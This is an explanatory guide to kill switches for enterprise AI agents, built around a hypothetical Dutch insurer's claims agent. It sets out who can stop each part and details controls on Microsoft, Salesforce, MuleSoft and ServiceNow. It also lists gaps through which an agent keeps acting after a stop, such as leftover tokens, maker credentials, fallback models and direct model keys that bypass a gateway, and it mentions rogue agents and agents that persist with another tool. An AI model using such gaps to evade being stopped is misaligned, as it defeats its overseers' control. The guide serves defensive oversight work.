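# Who can stop an enterprise AI agent: the platform vendor's controls and the customer's

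## Which company controls each part of an agent

An enterprise AI agent is software that does some of a company's work, such as answering customers or handling claims, by giving a language model instructions and acting on what the model returns. Many companies build their agents on rented platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce, which both use language models from other companies. So at least three companies are usually involved in one agent. The customer, which EU law calls the deployer, deploys the agent for its own staff or clients. The platform vendor, such as Microsoft or Salesforce, operates the service the agent runs on. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, makes the language model. Each of them can stop or change the agent, but none has every control.

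A kill switch is any control that stops an agent from acting, whoever holds it. Several companies control different parts of an agent, and switching off one part does not always stop the rest.

According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, an agent combines language models with instructions, knowledge sources, tools and triggers, among other things. For working out who can stop it, six parts matter:

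- the instructions
- the triggers that set the agent to work
- the tools it can use, with the credentials that let it into other systems
- the platform that runs it
- the service that hosts the model, meaning the computers on which the model runs and the company that operates them
- the model itself

### One claim, from email to payment

A hypothetical Dutch insurer has built a claims agent in Copilot Studio, inside its tenant, the separate space on Microsoft's shared platform that the insurer's administrators manage. The agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It checks each small household claim against the policy, then either orders a payment of up to €500 or passes the case to a claims handler. A policyholder emails a plumber's bill for €340 and a photograph of a burst pipe.

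The email sets off an event trigger. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that such a trigger sends data about the event to the agent through a connector, a ready-made link between two systems. Nobody at the insurer has to start the process. The insurer sets up the trigger, and Microsoft runs the infrastructure behind it. If the insurer removes the trigger or Microsoft withdraws the infrastructure, new claims sit unread in the mailbox.

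The agent then follows its instructions, which the insurer wrote and can rewrite at any time. They are the easiest part to change but the least reliable way to restrain the agent, because the model may not follow a €500 limit that exists only in its instructions. If the same limit is set in the payment system, it applies whatever the model does.

To look up the policy and order the payment, the agent needs somebody's credentials for other systems, some of which the insurer may rent from yet more companies. For event triggers, these have been the credentials of the employee who built the agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* and its training material, the trigger's connector can use no other account. If the IT department closes that employee's account, the trigger should fail sooner or later, which helps in an emergency but causes trouble if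 the maker has only changed jobs. The rule is loosening. itelio, an IT firm that republishes Microsoft's notices, carried one announcing a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on end users' credentials. An insurer that shares its agent this way has to consider many accounts instead of one.

The owner of a connected system can block the agent only from that system. If the agent lost access to the payment system, it could still read claims and write to policyholders.

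Copilot Studio, which Microsoft operates, connects these parts. Its central component is the harness, the software that sends the model the instructions and the claim, makes the tool calls specified in the model's replies, and returns the results to the model until the task is done. If Microsoft suspends the service (withdraws it temporarily) for one customer or for all, the affected agents stop, whichever model they use. The harness also affects what happens after a partial stop. In internal tests that Microsoft (2026) published in October, agents on its Copilot harness kept working on the problem in 84 to 91% of cases after a tool call failed, compared with fewer than 7% on its standard harness. This persistence is useful in normal operation, but in an emergency it is a reason to stop the agent itself, because an agent that has lost one tool may try to finish the claim with another.

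The harness passes the claim to the computers that run Claude, and the insurer has less information about who controls them. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026) reported that, as of June, data for Claude left Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centers, mostly in the United States. In November, Microsoft announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) that processing for customers in the EU and the neighbouring EFTA countries would move by the end of the year into the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process those customers' data within those countries. The announcement did not name the company that will operate the computers.

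The company that owns the cloud does not always operate the model. Claude can run on Microsoft's Azure cloud through Microsoft Foundry, a separate service for developers, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure, as InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) points out. One model can also have two operators. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), GPT-5.6 was to be available from both OpenAI's infrastructure and Microsoft's, and the administrator's new switch turned off only the copy run by OpenAI. If Claude's host goes offline, the insurer's agent loses its model even if Copilot Studio is working and Anthropic has not withdrawn Claude.

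Finally, Claude answers that the bill fits the policy and the insurer should pay €340. The insurer chose the model from Microsoft's dropdown list, to which Microsoft keeps adding models. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 began to appear in Copilot Studio on 11 November. Anthropic decides how long to offer a model and what to keep it from doing. Microsoft told customers at the release of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had limited the model's work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Such a limit can stop one request while the agent keeps running.

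For most Claude models in Copilot, Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company that processes customer data on Microsoft's behalf. The insurer in this example uses one of these models, so Microsoft's terms apply and Microsoft makes the promises to the insurer about the service. Microsoft also recognises independent processors, which handle data under their own terms and contract directly with the customer. Anthropic had this role for Fable 5 when the model arrived in Copilot. According to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a copy of a Microsoft notice from June 2026, Anthropic retains the model's prompts and responses, and an administrator has to switch the model on.

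Switching off an agent's model is a poor way to stop the agent, because it may keep running on another model. The insurer's administrators can switch off Anthropic's models for the tenant, but Microsoft then moves agents that used those models to another suitable model. An agent fails with an error only if there is none. When Claude launched in Copilot Studio in September 2025, Microsoft announced that the substitute was OpenAI's GPT-4o. An insurer that turned Claude off because of suspicious payments could therefore find the agent still paying claims, using a model that nobody at the insurer had tested for the job.

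### Three different powers

"Kill switch" runs together three powers: stopping the agent, keeping it running when someone else wants it stopped, and keeping it unchanged.

The insurer can stop its agent by removing the trigger or revoking the credentials. In Microsoft's administration tools, it can also block the agent, so that people in the tenant cannot use it, or quarantine it, which leaves it visible but unusable. Except for locks on the insurer's own systems, these controls are features of Microsoft's software and work only while that software does. None of them can reverse a payment that has already gone out.

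The insurer has no copy of Copilot Studio or Claude, so it cannot keep the agent running if Microsoft or Anthropic withdraws one of them. Customers of Fable 5 were in this position for 19 days in June 2026. In September 2025 Microsoft expected Anthropic's models to be ready for production use in Copilot Studio by the end of that year, but in March 2026 it was still telling customers in its documentation not to use them in production, and warning that they "might not be supported in the future". The insurer can prepare a fallback model, which the agent uses when its first choice is unavailable. Some platforms offer a little more. Salesforce's *Supported Models* describes an option to connect a model from the customer's own account with a provider such as Amazon or Google. The customer then relies on its own arrangement with that provider, but still needs Salesforce's platform to run the agent.

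Customers also have little power to keep an agent unchanged. When Microsoft replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot Studio in spring 2026, customers could delay the change once, for 30 days, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, another copy of a Microsoft notice. Agentforce defaults to a mix of models that Salesforce manages, and Salesforce reroutes requests to a replacement after a model's shutdown date.

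Even if a customer could keep one model version, its agent could still change. In Microsoft's October tests, changing the model made little difference to how many tasks agents passed. Moving from the standard harness to the Copilot harness raised the pass rate by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic one. These are Microsoft's figures for its own product, and the company said that existing agents would keep working as before. Still, they suggest that the platform vendor can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the model. Berry makes a similar point about the commercial relationship, saying that a choice of models frees customers from dependence on any one developer but ties them more closely to Microsoft.

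A new company can also join the chain if the customer does nothing. Microsoft scheduled OpenAI-run models to switch on by default on 24 July 2026 unless an administrator opted out. On 5 November Lamanna described Claude as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on there on 9 December unless an administrator had explicitly disabled it.

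Keeping an agent running can conflict with keeping it unchanged. Automatically replacing a missing model lets the agent continue processing claims, but it also makes a change that the insurer did not choose. The insurer may well prefer an error message if its compliance staff approved the agent on one particular model.

### Why each side wants its own switch

A platform vendor runs one service for many customers. An agent that loops endlessly or is used for fraud can take capacity from other customers or expose them to harm, so the vendor needs to be able to stop it without its owner's agreement. Capacity is limited. Microsoft warned of slowdowns and timeouts with outside models in Copilot Studio, and InfoQ quoted Foundry customers who had to request capacity for Claude through a form. Model developers also watch for misuse. According to InfoQ, automatic safeguards in Foundry can flag content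 for review by Anthropic's trust and safety staff. Vendors and developers also have to obey the law, even when their customers disagree with a particular order.

The customer wants a switch because it is responsible for what the agent does. Microsoft's overview of Copilot Studio tells customers that an agent they create is their "own product or service" and that they are "solely responsible" for its design, development and implementation. The passage is in a notice mainly about medical use, but this wording covers any agent. The insurer also knows things that Microsoft does not. An agent that approves the wrong claims quickly and without technical errors looks healthy to the vendor. Only someone who knows the policies would see a reason to stop it, so the vendor's switch can't replace the customer's in such a case.

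Governments operate none of the six parts, but they can order the companies that do. An order to the insurer might stop a single agent, while an order forcing Anthropic to withdraw a model could affect customers on every platform that offers it. The order could come from a government other than the customer's own. Microsoft and Anthropic are American companies, and according to InfoQ, Anthropic falls under the US CLOUD Act, a law on access to data, even when it serves European customers.

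### Controls over the insurer's claims agent

News of a stop tends to pass between parties that have a contract with each other. Microsoft announces planned changes to administrators in its Message Center and lets customers subscribe to notices of changes in its list of subprocessors. Neither channel reaches claims handlers or policyholders unless the insurer passes the news on.

| Part | Who can stop it | How widely the stop reaches | Who is told |
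|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The insurer | This agent | Whoever the insurer decides to tell |
| Triggers | The insurer; Microsoft, which runs the trigger service | Insurer: automatic starts of this agent. Microsoft: possibly many tenants | Insurer's stop: its own staff. Microsoft's planned changes: administrators |
| Tools and credentials | The insurer; the owner of each connected system | One system or account, and every agent that depends on it | The account's administrator; others may learn of it only from failed tasks |
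| Platform (Copilot Studio) | The insurer, within its tenant; Microsoft | Insurer: one agent or more in its tenant. Microsoft: one tenant or all | Administrators, for planned changes; notice of a sudden suspension depends on the contract |
| Model hosting | The host (Anthropic, as of June 2026); Microsoft, by sending it no more requests | Every Copilot customer whose requests go to that host | Microsoft, then the insurer through Microsoft |
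| Model (Claude) | Anthropic; Microsoft, on its own platforms; the insurer, for its tenant | Anthropic: potentially every platform. Microsoft: its customers. Insurer: its tenant, where agents may continue on another model | The insurer through Microsoft; directly from Anthropic only if the two have their own contract |
| Any of these, by government order | A government with authority over the company concerned | As far as that company's own control reaches, unless the order is narrower | The company that receives the order; the insurer, if law and contract allow |

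## Stopping an agent on Microsoft's platforms

Microsoft's customers have several controls for stopping an agent, spread over four administration tools, and each acts on a different part of the agent. Besides the block and the quarantine, customers can use Stop in Microsoft Foundry, which releases the computers the agent runs on, or disable the agent's identity to keep it from signing in to other systems. The block is the simplest of these controls, but it may do little to stop the Dutch insurer's claims agent, which starts when an email arrives.

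An administrator first has to look up where an agent was built, because that determines which controls work. They do this in Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, which became generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). Agent 365 replaces the separate agent registry in Entra, Microsoft's identity and sign-in service, according to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026). By November, customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft (2026) announced at its Ignite conference.

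| Control | Who can use it | What it stops | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (Microsoft 365 admin center) | AI Administrator, Global Administrator | People's use of the agent in Copilot, Teams and Outlook; for SharePoint and Foundry agents, only in Copilot Chat | Unblock |
| Uninstall (same place) | Same roles | Use of an installed Microsoft or external agent | Install again |
| Delete (same place) | Same roles | Agent Builder agents only, for all users within about 24 hours | Impossible |
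| Quarantine (Power Platform API) | AI, Power Platform or Global Administrator | Use of a Copilot Studio agent, but not of a classic chatbot | Lift the quarantine |
| Stop (Foundry) | Foundry Owner of the application | A published agent application, on every channel | Start |
| Disable identity (Entra) | Agent ID Administrator; the agent's owner or sponsor | New access tokens for the agent | Enable, by an administrator or owner |

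### Block, uninstall and delete

To block an agent, an administrator opens Agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center, chooses All agents, selects the agent, then selects Block and saves. Microsoft reserves important governance actions there for AI Administrators and Global Administrators, so people in other roles can see a problem but can't act on it.

A block covers the whole tenant. According to Microsoft's instructions, a block on an agent built in Copilot Studio or in Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Copilot, applies in Microsoft 365 Copilot and other Microsoft 365 products, such as Teams and Outlook. The instructions don't specify how long a block takes to work. They also don't mention websites or mobile apps, where companies can run agents too, so the insurer shouldn't assume that a block will stop an agent on its public website.

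Blocking has a much narrower effect on agents from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and from Foundry. It affects them only in Copilot Chat, although Microsoft's guidance for Foundry agents describes an effect on Teams as well as Copilot. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* (2025) states that a blocked SharePoint agent keeps working in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams. A blocked Foundry agent likewise remains fully functional in the Foundry portal and wherever else developers have connected it.

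Uninstalling removes a Microsoft or external agent for everyone or for chosen users. Unlike a block, it does not forbid the agent's use, so it is better suited to routine cleanup than to an emergency.

Deletion is a poor emergency control. In the admin center it works only on Agent Builder agents, and it permanently removes the agent, its files and their storage container. For up to 24 hours, people who had access may still see the agent in their list, though they can't interact with it. An insurer that deletes an agent after a suspicious payment may also destroy material it needs to find out what went wrong.

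An administrator who doesn't yet know which agent is at fault can select "No users" under Agents, Settings, User access, which Microsoft says bars everyone in the organisation from agents. Microsoft's own Researcher and Analyst agents still stay available to people with a Copilot licence, according to its *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), and an administrator has to block each of them separately. The built-in agents in Teams have their own switches in the Teams admin center, which Microsoft scheduled for July 2026 in *Governance for built-in agents in the Teams admin center*.

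A script can block a long list of agents faster than an administrator can by hand. michev.info's *Primer*, from May 2026, contains one that blocks every third-party agent in a tenant through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's programming interface for Microsoft 365. It needs an Agent 365 licence and a signed-in administrator. At that time the interface did not accept these calls from an unattended application, so a company's monitoring software could not block an agent when nobody was signed in.

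### Quarantine, call by call

Quarantine is the better choice for the insurer's agent because it acts on the agent itself rather than on one product's list of agents. The administrator applies it through the Power Platform API, which programs use to manage Copilot Studio and related products.

To follow Microsoft's instructions, the administrator needs the agent's Bot ID and the Environment ID of the workspace that holds it. The calls also need a user access token from Entra, which the administrator gets through a registered application with the permission CopilotStudio.AdminActions.Invoke. Registering that application during an incident would waste time, so the insurer should do it beforehand and keep the identifiers of its important agents on file. It should also check old scripts for calls that use Copilot Studio's former name, Power Virtual Agents, because Microsoft has deprecated those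 calls.

The calls then go in this order:

1. **Read the status.** A GET request to the agent's quarantine address returns a true-or-false value, isBotQuarantined, and the time of the last update. This shows whether a colleague has already acted.
2. **Set the quarantine.** A POST request ending in SetAsQuarantined makes the agent unusable. The response confirms the change of status.
3. **Check it.** The administrator repeats the GET request, looks for "true" and a new time, and then tries to use the agent.
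4. **Lift it.** After the investigation, a POST request ending in SetAsUnquarantined makes the agent usable again. Another GET request confirms the new status.

Makers can see in Copilot Studio that an agent is quarantined, and they can edit it but can't test it. Users who try to talk to it get an error message. A claims handler who hasn't heard about the quarantine will probably take this for an ordinary fault and report it to the helpdesk.

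Trying the agent after quarantining it matters because the API can report success when the agent is still available. If the target is a classic chatbot, which Microsoft labels v1, the call to quarantine it returns 200 OK, the web code for success, but the chatbot stays available. The call to lift the quarantine also returns 200 OK, even though the quarantine never took effect. An insurer with classic chatbots needs another way to stop them, such as taking them off its website, and should find that out before an incident.

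### Stopping a Foundry agent

Foundry's Stop control does more than a block. It releases the computing resources behind the agent and makes it unavailable in Teams, Copilot, Foundry and any program that calls it. But it works only on an agent application, which Foundry creates when a developer publishes an agent. An unpublished agent has no Stop control, so an administrator can only delete it or disable its identity. Administrators can tell the two apart by the resource ID under "Platform details" in the Microsoft 365 admin center, which contains "/applications/" for a published application and "/agents/" for an unpublished agent.

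A Stop button appears at the top of the agent's page if the administrator has the Foundry Owner role for the application. Many administrators won't have this role, because Entra and Azure manage permissions separately. A Global Administrator can follow a prompt to raise their own access and take the role. An AI Administrator can't, and has to ask the agent's owner or a Global Administrator. This is a weak point at night or during a holiday, because the person who can block an agent may be unable to stop it.

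Raising access this way gives the administrator access to every Azure subscription in the tenant. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to remove the Foundry role and then the wider access as soon as they have finished.

Stop also acts on Azure resources that Microsoft says "might serve multiple tenants or teams". If a software company runs one agent application for ten customers, stopping the application takes the agent away from all ten. In an active security threat, Microsoft advises administrators to stop the agent first and tell the resource owners afterwards. If the agent is misbehaving but poses no security risk, Microsoft advises contacting the owners first and stopping the agent only if it is doing active harm.

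Stop halts every deployment (running version) of the application, but Start in the admin center restarts only the most recent one. An administrator who needs the others has to start them through the API. Deletion is permanent, and Microsoft recommends Stop over Delete in every case.

### Disabling an agent's identity

An agent needs a token, a temporary digital pass, to sign in to another system. Entra issues these tokens and stops issuing them to an agent once somebody disables the agent's identity. To do this, an Agent ID Administrator opens Entra ID > Agents > Agent identities in the Entra admin center, selects the agent and chooses Disable. The step is reversible because the identity and its records remain. Administrators can also disable several identities at once.

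An agent's owner, who handles its technical administration, or its sponsor, who answers for its purpose, can disable it from their own list of agents. This is the only Microsoft control that someone outside the IT department can readily use, and it has the same effect as disabling the agent from the admin center. Only an owner or administrator can turn the agent back on, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of a change in Microsoft's documentation. The insurer could make its head of claims the sponsor, who could then stop the agent on a Sunday but would need an owner or administrator to restart it.

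An administrator can also disable a blueprint, the template from which agent identities are created, but this calls for more care. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log that briefly summarizes documentation changes, records that the command is now "Disable in all tenants" and that using it may cause related agents in other companies' tenants to fail.

A company can block agents across its whole tenant with Conditional Access, the Entra rules that decide who gets a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three blocking policies. The first covers agents that sign in under their own identity, the second covers agents that have their own user accounts, and the third stops employees from signing in to agents or having agents act for them. Blocking all agents requires all three. When an agent works on behalf of a signed-in employee, Entra applies its rules to the employee,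 so a policy aimed at agent identities does not block that agent.

Microsoft's steps for creating these policies end with the setting "Report-only", which records what a policy would have blocked but blocks nothing. This is useful for testing, but an administrator who follows only these steps in an emergency will not stop any agents. Administrators also need to check their licence, because Microsoft's instructions ask for Entra ID P1, but the change log lists a newer requirement of Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 together with Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3.

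Some older agents from Copilot Studio and Foundry have no agent identity and appear in Entra as ordinary applications. Microsoft offers two reversible controls for applications: disabling sign-in, which affects one tenant, and deactivation, which affects every tenant that uses the application. In September 2026 Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities automatically. Until the move is complete, an administrator who can't find an agent under Agent identities should look among the applications.

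### Work in progress, triggers and old credentials

Microsoft's instructions for these controls leave three practical questions open.

Microsoft's instructions for blocking and quarantine don't cover what happens to a task already under way. The claims agent might finish its current claim or stop halfway. Stopping a Foundry application removes the computers running the task, which should end it, but Microsoft doesn't describe the state the work is left in. On disabling identities, the company warns only that existing agents "might begin to fail". The insurer should expect some half-finished cases, such as a claim with a payment order but no record of the decision, and have a claims handler look for them.

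Triggers are a bigger gap for the claims agent, because no person starts it. Microsoft describes both the block and the quarantine by their effect on people who try to use an agent. A quarantined agent should not be able to run, no matter what starts it, but the quarantine instructions don't cover event triggers or schedules. They also don't cover whether emails that arrive during the quarantine will start the agent once the administrator lifts the quarantine. The safe course is to switch off the trigger separately and sort the waiting emails before switching the trigger back on.

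Disabling an agent's identity prevents it from getting new tokens, but Microsoft's instructions do not cover tokens it already holds. Access tokens generally work until they expire unless the receiving system checks for revocation, so the agent may keep some access for a while.

A disabled agent may also have access that never depended on its own identity. An agent's tools can sign in with the credentials of its maker, the employee who built it, as the insurer's email trigger does. Disabling the agent's identity probably leaves such a connection intact, because the sign-in uses the employee's account. itelio carried a notice of a control, due for preview in August 2025, that lets administrators forbid makers' credentials for tools. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) still listed such a control as in development. The insurer should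 keep its own list of the accounts each agent uses.

### Automatic stops

Every control described so far needs a person to notice the problem. Microsoft has begun to automate this, but some of what it has announced is not yet available to customers.

Microsoft explains that when a user sends a request to a Copilot Studio agent, the agent makes a plan that includes the tools it intends to use, and Copilot Studio sends the plan to an external monitor before the agent carries it out. The monitor can be Microsoft Defender or another company's security product, and it can block a suspicious action without stopping the agent. Microsoft set general availability of this control for 10 December 2025, according to a notice reproduced by itelio.

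It is less clear whether administrators can set rules that block a risky agent outright. Microsoft promises to "auto block risky agents" in *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025), a product roadmap entry marked "Launched" since 12 May 2026. On the same day, Microsoft told administrators in *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* (2026) that the release contained only bulk actions that they start themselves, and that rule-based automation would follow. As of June, the settings guide listed two such actions: installing Microsoft's agents and giving ownerless agents a new owner. The notice and the guide are more specific than the roadmap entry, so an insurer should not rely on automatic blocking unless it can find the rule in its own admin center and make it work on a test agent.

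On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a more ambitious set of controls. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents them as part of Microsoft 365 E7 and of Project Perception, the company's security system built from AI agents. According to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Dynamic Agent Risk gives each agent a score, which rises when the agent departs from what its user or organisation intended. Dynamic Conditional Access then restricts the agent in stages. The agent may first be limited to reading, without being able to change anything. Next, its more consequential actions may need a person's approval, and at the highest risk the system isolates or stops it.

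Two other parts of the announcement support this. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent access for one task and withdraws it when the task ends. Guardian Agents investigate changes in an agent's score and can contain the agent, either after a person approves or on their own, under rules that people set.

The middle stages would be the most useful for the claims agent, because an agent that can read claims but not order payments does little financial harm and still provides part of the service. However, the score may miss the mistakes that matter most to an insurer. It draws on signals from identity, device, cloud and network tools, and an agent that misreads a policy and pays the wrong claim through the usual system may produce none of these signals.

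Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) found no release dates in Microsoft's posts and cited a GeekWire report that the controls were in private preview, open only to selected customers. It put the price of E7 at $99 per user per month and gave the Agent 365 add-on plus Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 as the alternative. Microsoft's Agent 365 highlights at Ignite on 17 November listed Dynamic Agent Risk as moving to preview. That makes the score visible to more customers, but the score cannot stop an agent by itself.

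| Automatic control | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time protection in Copilot Studio | Refuses a suspicious action | General availability set for 10 December 2025 |
| Rules that block risky agents | Would block the whole agent | "Launched" on the roadmap; missing from the settings guide as of June 2026 |
| Inactivity policy in Entra | Disables an identity after 90 days without use | Preview |
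| Dynamic Agent Risk | Scores each agent | Preview, announced 17 November 2026 |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Restricts, isolates or stops a risky agent | Announced 19 October 2026; no release date as of 27 October |
| Dynamic Permissions | Ends access when the task ends | Same |
| Guardian Agents | Investigate and contain other agents | Same |

Microsoft is also giving Entra identities to agents that run on Salesforce Agentforce, ServiceNow and other connected platforms, in a rollout due to finish in December 2026. Administrators will then be able to revoke an outside agent's access through Entra, but the agent will still run on the other company's platform.

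### Stopping one agent on every channel

Suppose the insurer sees three payments to the same bank account for three different burst pipes. Its administrators could proceed as follows.

1. **Stop the payments.** The owner of the payment system blocks orders from the account the agent uses. This works whatever happens on Microsoft's side, and it makes the later tests safe.
2. **Identify the agent.** The registry in Agent 365 gives its platform and owner. The administrator notes the time, which the later checks will need.
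3. **Stop the agent itself.** For a Copilot Studio agent this means quarantine, and for a published Foundry application it means Stop. A SharePoint agent needs a block for Copilot Chat, and the owner of the SharePoint site has to deal with it there.
4. **Switch off its triggers,** including any schedules.
5. **Cut its access.** An administrator or the sponsor disables the agent's identity. The IT department then closes the connections that use the maker's account or anybody else's.
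6. **Block the agent** in the Microsoft 365 admin center, so that staff stop trying to use it in Copilot, Teams and Outlook.

A success message isn't enough to confirm that an agent has stopped, as the classic chatbot shows. An employee without administrator rights should try the agent everywhere people could reach it, including the public website. Somebody should also email a test claim from an outside address and see whether anything happens to it.

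The best evidence that the agent has stopped is in the systems it acts on. The insurer should search the payment system, the claims system and the mailbox's sent items for anything the agent did after the recorded time. Microsoft's Entra sign-in logs can show whether the agent is still trying to authenticate, but work done through the maker's account will probably appear there under the maker's name. The insurer should keep checking for longer than the agent's longest normal task and the lifetime of any token it might still hold. If a refused payment order appears in the payment system during that time, the agent is still running, probably through a connection or trigger that nobody had listed.

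## Stopping an agent on Salesforce, ServiceNow and other platforms

Salesforce customers stop an Agentforce agent mainly by deactivating it, which makes it unavailable to its users. Some ordinary edits also require deactivation, so an inactive agent may be faulty or just under maintenance. ServiceNow has an automatic kill switch, but it deals with one narrow fault and by default only sends warnings. On any platform, customers can also revoke the credentials that give an agent access to other systems.

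Suppose the Dutch insurer has two more agents. One runs on Agentforce and answers policyholders' questions in a chat window on the insurer's website. The other runs on ServiceNow, a platform for IT support and other internal work, and sorts the computer problems that employees report.

### Deactivating an Agentforce agent

An administrator can deactivate the chat agent in Agentforce Builder, the screen where customers set up their agents. Developers have two other ways. In the code editor VS Code, they right-click one of the agent's files and choose "AFDX: Deactivate Agent", according to Salesforce's *Manage an Agent with Agentforce DX*. On the command line, they use the command described in Salesforce's *agent deactivate*. Here it is with invented names for the insurer's agent and its org, Salesforce's word for a tenant:

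`sf agent deactivate --api-name Policy_Chat --target-org insurer-live`

If the user omits the agent's name, the command lists the agents and waits for a choice. The insurer should keep the complete command in its emergency instructions so that nobody has to guess between similar names. Whoever runs the command also needs either "Manage AI Agents" together with the permissions for that type of agent, or the broader "Customize Application" permission, according to Salesforce's guide to customer-facing agents (2025).

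The insurer's routing determines where new chats go. The setup in Salesforce's guide offers each new chat to the agent first. If the agent is unavailable, the chat goes to a queue for human staff, so policyholders reach a person if someone is on duty.

Salesforce's instructions for deactivating an agent don't cover chats that are already open. A similar command in Microsoft Foundry blocks new sessions but lets open ones finish, according to Microsoft's *Disable an agent*. If Agentforce works the same way, an agent that is giving policyholders wrong advice could keep doing so in open chats after it is deactivated. The insurer can check by starting a chat with a test agent, deactivating the agent and sending another message. Salesforce records every messaging session, which should help staff find the policyholders who need a correction.

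Customers must also deactivate an agent to add or remove its topics (the kinds of request it handles) or its actions (the things it can do) and, according to Salesforce's guide, to change its connections to chat and other channels. This presumably keeps users away from a half-edited agent. But because agents are also switched off for editing, a colleague who finds one that was stopped in an emergency may think somebody forgot to switch it back on. Activating it would make it available to users immediately. The insurer needs a way to mark an agent that must stay off, even if it is only a shared list.

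Deactivation also makes an investigation harder, because the preview tools in VS Code and on the command line don't work with an inactive agent. To reproduce a fault with those tools, developers need an active copy, preferably in a test org that policyholders can't reach.

Agent versions reduce the need for routine deactivation. Watkins (2025), a developer advocate at Salesforce, describes how a customer can copy an agent, edit and test the inactive copy, and then activate it in place of the old version without downtime. A customer can keep up to 20 versions. Gearset, which makes deployment tools for Salesforce, reports that since the Winter '26 release customers have been able to use versions to avoid deactivating agents during deployments. If the insurer works this way, an inactive agent is more likely to have been switched off because of a problem, and staff will be less inclined to switch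 it back on.

The insurer can also return to an earlier version instead of stopping the agent completely. If wrong answers began after Tuesday's edit, it can activate Monday's version and keep the chat open. This doesn't help if the fault is in the model or in the data the agent reads.

Customers who move to Salesforce's new builder should update their emergency instructions, which may still refer to the old agent. When they activate a rebuilt agent, Salesforce automatically deactivates the original, according to Salesforce's *Enhance Your Agents in the New Agentforce Builder*, but they can keep the original in their org.

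### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting business systems, offers a kill switch that cuts an agent off from its language model. The switch works at a gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between systems. The agent sends its requests to a model proxy, an address on the gateway that forwards them to the model, and the switch refuses requests from a blocked agent. The feature is available only on Omni Gateways that customers manage themselves, according to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*.

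The gateway identifies an agent by the signed token (a JSON Web Token, or JWT) that comes with each request. The token contains claims, which are statements about the caller, and the customer's sign-in service issues it. An administrator sets up three policies on each model proxy:

- JWT Validation checks that the token is genuine.
- Rogue Agent Detection looks for suspicious requests and flags the agent.
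- Agent Kill Switch blocks the agent once somebody has decided to quarantine it.

The second and third policies must read the agent's identity from the same claim, or the kill switch may not block the agent that the detector flagged. Administrators can also type the names of blocked agents into the policy. The gateway then looks for an exact match, so one wrong character lets the agent through.

The detector has built-in rules for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads). Customers can also write their own. If they choose no rules, the detector forwards every request and flags nothing.

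A flagged agent keeps running until an administrator opens Governance > Security, reviews the agent's history and selects "Quarantine agent". "Restore Model Access" reverses the quarantine. After sending an alert, the detector by default waits an hour before sending another about the same agent and the same kind of problem, so if an administrator misses the first alert, the agent may keep running in the meantime.

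The quarantine blocks the agent only at model proxies that have the Agent Kill Switch policy. If a developer has given the agent a key for calling the model directly, the agent bypasses the gateway and can continue to read files, write to customers and order payments. An agent that uses the gateway can't get new answers from its model, but its credentials for other systems still work, and the ordinary program code around the model may finish a job it has already begun. The insurer should therefore revoke the agent's credentials as well.

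MuleSoft's general availability announcement promises more than its documentation describes. The announcement lists stops for a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant. It also describes blocking a quarantined agent at every model proxy at once and having other agents refuse its requests. The documentation covers only quarantining an agent, and only at proxies where an administrator has applied the policy. A customer should rely on the documented controls until its own tests confirm the rest. MuleSoft recommends practising a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't in live use.

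This kill switch may not cover the insurer's Agentforce chat agent, even though Salesforce owns MuleSoft. The block works only if the agent's requests pass through one of the insurer's own proxies, and by default Agentforce uses models that Salesforce manages.

### ServiceNow's automatic kill switch

ServiceNow built its automatic kill switch to stop agents that start too often. Suppose the insurer's IT agent starts whenever somebody updates a support ticket, and it updates the ticket itself when it finishes. Its own update could then start it again. Each start uses "assists", ServiceNow's billing units for AI work, so the insurer would pay for a loop that does nothing useful.

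According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), the kill switch counts how often a trigger starts an agent on the same record, such as a support ticket. The default threshold is five starts per record within 24 hours, on at least 25 records, for three days in a row. A trigger therefore starts the agent at least 375 times before the kill switch disables it. Customers can change these values in ServiceNow's system properties.

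They also choose one of three modes. "Off" only records activity. "Warn_only", the default, sends emails but never disables a trigger, so a customer that keeps this setting has no automatic stop. "Enforce" sends the same warnings on the first two days and disables the trigger on the third.

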